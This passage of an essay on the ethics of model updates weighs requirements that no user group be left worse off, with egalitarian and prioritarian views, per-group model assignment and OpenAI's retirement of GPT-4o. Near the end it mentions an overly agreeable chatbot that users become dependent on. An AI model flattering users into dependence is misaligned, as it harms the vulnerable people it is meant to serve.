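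The old model may serve speakers of one language better only because its training data contained more of that language. The best argument for protecting that advantage is that people plan around what they have. A business that has written hundreds of prompts for one model loses that work when the model changes, while a business that never had the model loses nothing. This is a good reason to protect users while they adapt, but a poor one for protecting their advantage permanently.

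The requirement can also block a large gain to a badly served group because of a small loss elsewhere. Suppose an update raises group B's accuracy from 40% to 70% and lowers group A's from 95% to 93%. If no group may lose more than one point, the update fails. Blocking it spares A two wrong answers per hundred but leaves B with 30 more than it would otherwise get. The developer should first look for a way to help B without hurting A, as the face-analysis companies largely did when they improved accuracy for darker-skinned women. If there isn't one, it should release the update and explain why. The requirement should therefore be a presumption that allows exceptions, rather than an absolute rule.

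Developers also object that hardly any update would pass. In April 2025, OpenAI's Ted Sanders wrote that it is impossible to prevent regressions on every use case, especially where customers have tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of those losses disappear once customers rewrite their prompts, so a fair test should allow for rewriting. Testing a fixed list of groups makes the requirement achievable, though testing many groups still takes a lot of data.

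But the argument for the requirement applies to anyone who loses, on the list or not, so the developer needs a reason for including some groups and leaving out others. Good reasons to include a group are that its members have a lot at stake, can't easily switch to another product, or have lost out in earlier updates. Everyone else should still get notice and an explanation.

Some losses are intended. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's score for avoiding encouraging emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in the August 2025 version to 0.976 in the October 2025 version, where higher is better. OpenAI counts this as an improvement, but it is a loss for users who valued that kind of closeness with the model.

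Whether a user who loses help in an update has a complaint depends on who the help put at risk. Nobody is entitled to help with building a weapon, so losing it is not grounds for complaint. If the help endangers only the user, their opinion of it deserves some weight, and the developer needs evidence that it does harm. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

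A safety fix can also affect people it was not meant for. About a fifth of the posts with demands in Wu's data opposed interventions such as OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations. A novelist writing a suicide scene might have the same complaint. The developer should specify which kinds of help the update is meant to remove, exclude them from the comparison, and check that no group is worse off on the rest.

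### Averages, priority and equality

Other aims lead to different updates. Suppose A and B are the same size, the current model scores 80% for A and 60% for B, and the developer has four candidates to replace it:

| Aim that favours the update | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 92% | 58% | 75% |
| Priority to the worst off | 76% | 68% | 72% |
| Equality alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
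| No group worse off | 83% | 62% | 72.5% |

Maximizing the average counts a point equally whoever receives it. Parfit contrasts this with the priority view, under which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though a large enough gain to the better off can still outweigh a small gain to the worse off. In the table, the priority update beats the highest-average one if a point for B is worth more than 1.6 points for A.

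This method never ranks the update that harms nobody first, whatever weight it gives B's points. Requiring that no group be left worse off limits B's gain to 2 points when it could have been 8, because the larger gain would take 4 points from A. The requirement also doesn't help a developer choose between two updates that pass, so the developer needs a second aim, such as the highest average among the updates that harm no group.

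Equality has a more basic problem, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. The equal update in the table lowers A's score by 20 points without raising B's, yet someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say this update is better than the current model in one respect. Parfit compares such a change to blinding the sighted without helping the blind.

Most egalitarians reply that they also care about people's welfare, so they would never choose such an outcome overall. Parfit answers that this misses the objection, which is that levelling down isn't good in any respect. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian philosopher, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. Parfit thought the objection had great force but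 was not decisive. The priority view avoids it because, on that view, B's low score matters whether or not A's is higher.

Levelling down happens in products even though few people would defend it. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell explain why, using an imaginary lung cancer test that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first relabels borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. Eventually, further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The easiest way to close it is to relabel borderline white patients as low risk, which misses more of their cancers and helps nobody.

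They ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard examples, and in both the gap between groups shrank partly because results got worse for the better-served group. They propose instead setting a minimum rate that the model must reach for every group. This minimum would work well alongside a test for losses, since each catches problems the other misses.

The levelling-down objection applies only to losses that benefit nobody, so it doesn't show that an update must leave no group worse off. In the priority update, A's loss comes with an 8-point gain for B, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on the earlier argument about imposing losses.

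### Giving each group the model that serves it better

If the new model is better for A and worse for B, the developer could give it only to A. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, set out conditions for deciding when to use a group's personal data to make predictions about its members. Write R_g(h) for model h's error rate on group g, h₀ for the generic model and h_g for the personalized model when it receives g's data. For every group g and every other group g′, they require

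R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′).

The first condition, rationality, means the group does at least as well as it would with the generic model. The second, envy-freeness, means its members wouldn't get better predictions by claiming to belong to another group. If a group does worse with personalization than with the generic model, the developer can give that group the generic model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that screens for sleep apnea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. The last column shows the results after applying their remedy.

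| Group | Patients | Generic model's error | Personalized model's error | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | Personalized |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | Generic |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | Personalized |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | Personalized |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | Generic |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | Personalized |
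| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 19.1% using both |

Using both models removes the two losses and lowers the overall error. The losses are small, about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women. The table shows errors on the training data, but the paper reports the same effects on test data.

When the choice is instead between an old and a new model, both conditions hold if each group gets the one that is better for it. No group is worse off, and nobody can expect better answers by posing as a member of another group, because that group gets one of the same two models.

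The developer would again need sensitive information about who belongs to which group, and here a wrong guess would send someone to the wrong model. OpenAI already makes one such guess, predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18. Choosing a model automatically can also go wrong for other reasons. When GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the automatic switcher had sometimes made GPT-5 perform significantly worse (The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025)).

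Sorting people by sex or race may also be illegal. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that bans on direct discrimination forbid treating someone less favourably on such grounds. Even if each group gets the model that is more accurate for it, the old model might be slower or lack new features, and a woman over 60 could fairly object that the company had refused her the new one because of her age and sex. Doctors routinely use models that take sex and age into account, but a lender who did the same would take a serious legal risk.

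Choosing a model based on the request is usually safer than choosing one based on the user, because a developer can send Bengali messages or legal questions to the old model without recording anything new about the sender. This won't help a group whose requests look like everyone else's.

### Keeping the old version available

Letting users choose a model avoids sorting them into groups, and it helps people whose needs differ from their group's. But when OpenAI restored GPT-4o, people on the free plan who preferred it had to pay at least $20 a month to use it (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

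This also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's later figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure covers all users, including those who weren't allowed to choose it, so the share among paying customers must have been higher.

Old models take up computing power that newer ones could use. Altman limited another older model, GPT-4.5, to the most expensive individual plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI also argues that retiring models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use. These are good reasons to set an end date, but they don't justify short notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, but ChatGPT users got 15 days, far less than businesses that use the API can usually expect.

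Keeping a model's name in the menu isn't enough if the model behind it changes. OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations even when users had selected GPT-4o. Wu also found that OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o version that ChatGPT users knew. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024, and the API address that served the later version closed on 17 February 2026.

Letting users choose between the old and new models works badly when the old one is dangerous to the people most likely to choose it. Someone who has become dependent on an overly agreeable chatbot may be the least willing to give it up. In that case the developer has a good reason to withdraw the model, but users still need time and help to move on.

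### Repairing the loss before release

A developer who finds a loss in testing can try to fix it before anyone experiences it. OpenAI tried to fix the losses of GPT-4o's users only after they had experienced them. It says their complaints shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought a better personality, more help with creative work and settings for warmth, and it gave these improvements as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. Many users evidently disagreed, since posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement. Asking some of them to try the replacement before GPT-4o was retired would have shown whether the fixes had worked.

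Some repairs are very effective. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied a model that predicts deaths among patients with acute kidney injury. It was wrong for 55.5% of Black women, worse than a coin toss. Training a separate model on only Black women's data cut the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

But fixing one group's loss can create a loss for another group. In a model for heart patients, encoding age and sex differently removed a loss for older men but introduced one for older women. No single repair worked across all six clinical datasets tested, so the developer has to test every group again after each repair.

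Repairs also take time, and A has to wait for an improvement that is ready while the developer fixes B's problem. If the two groups' requests are easy to tell apart, the developer can release the update to A immediately and keep B on the old model until the repair passes testing.
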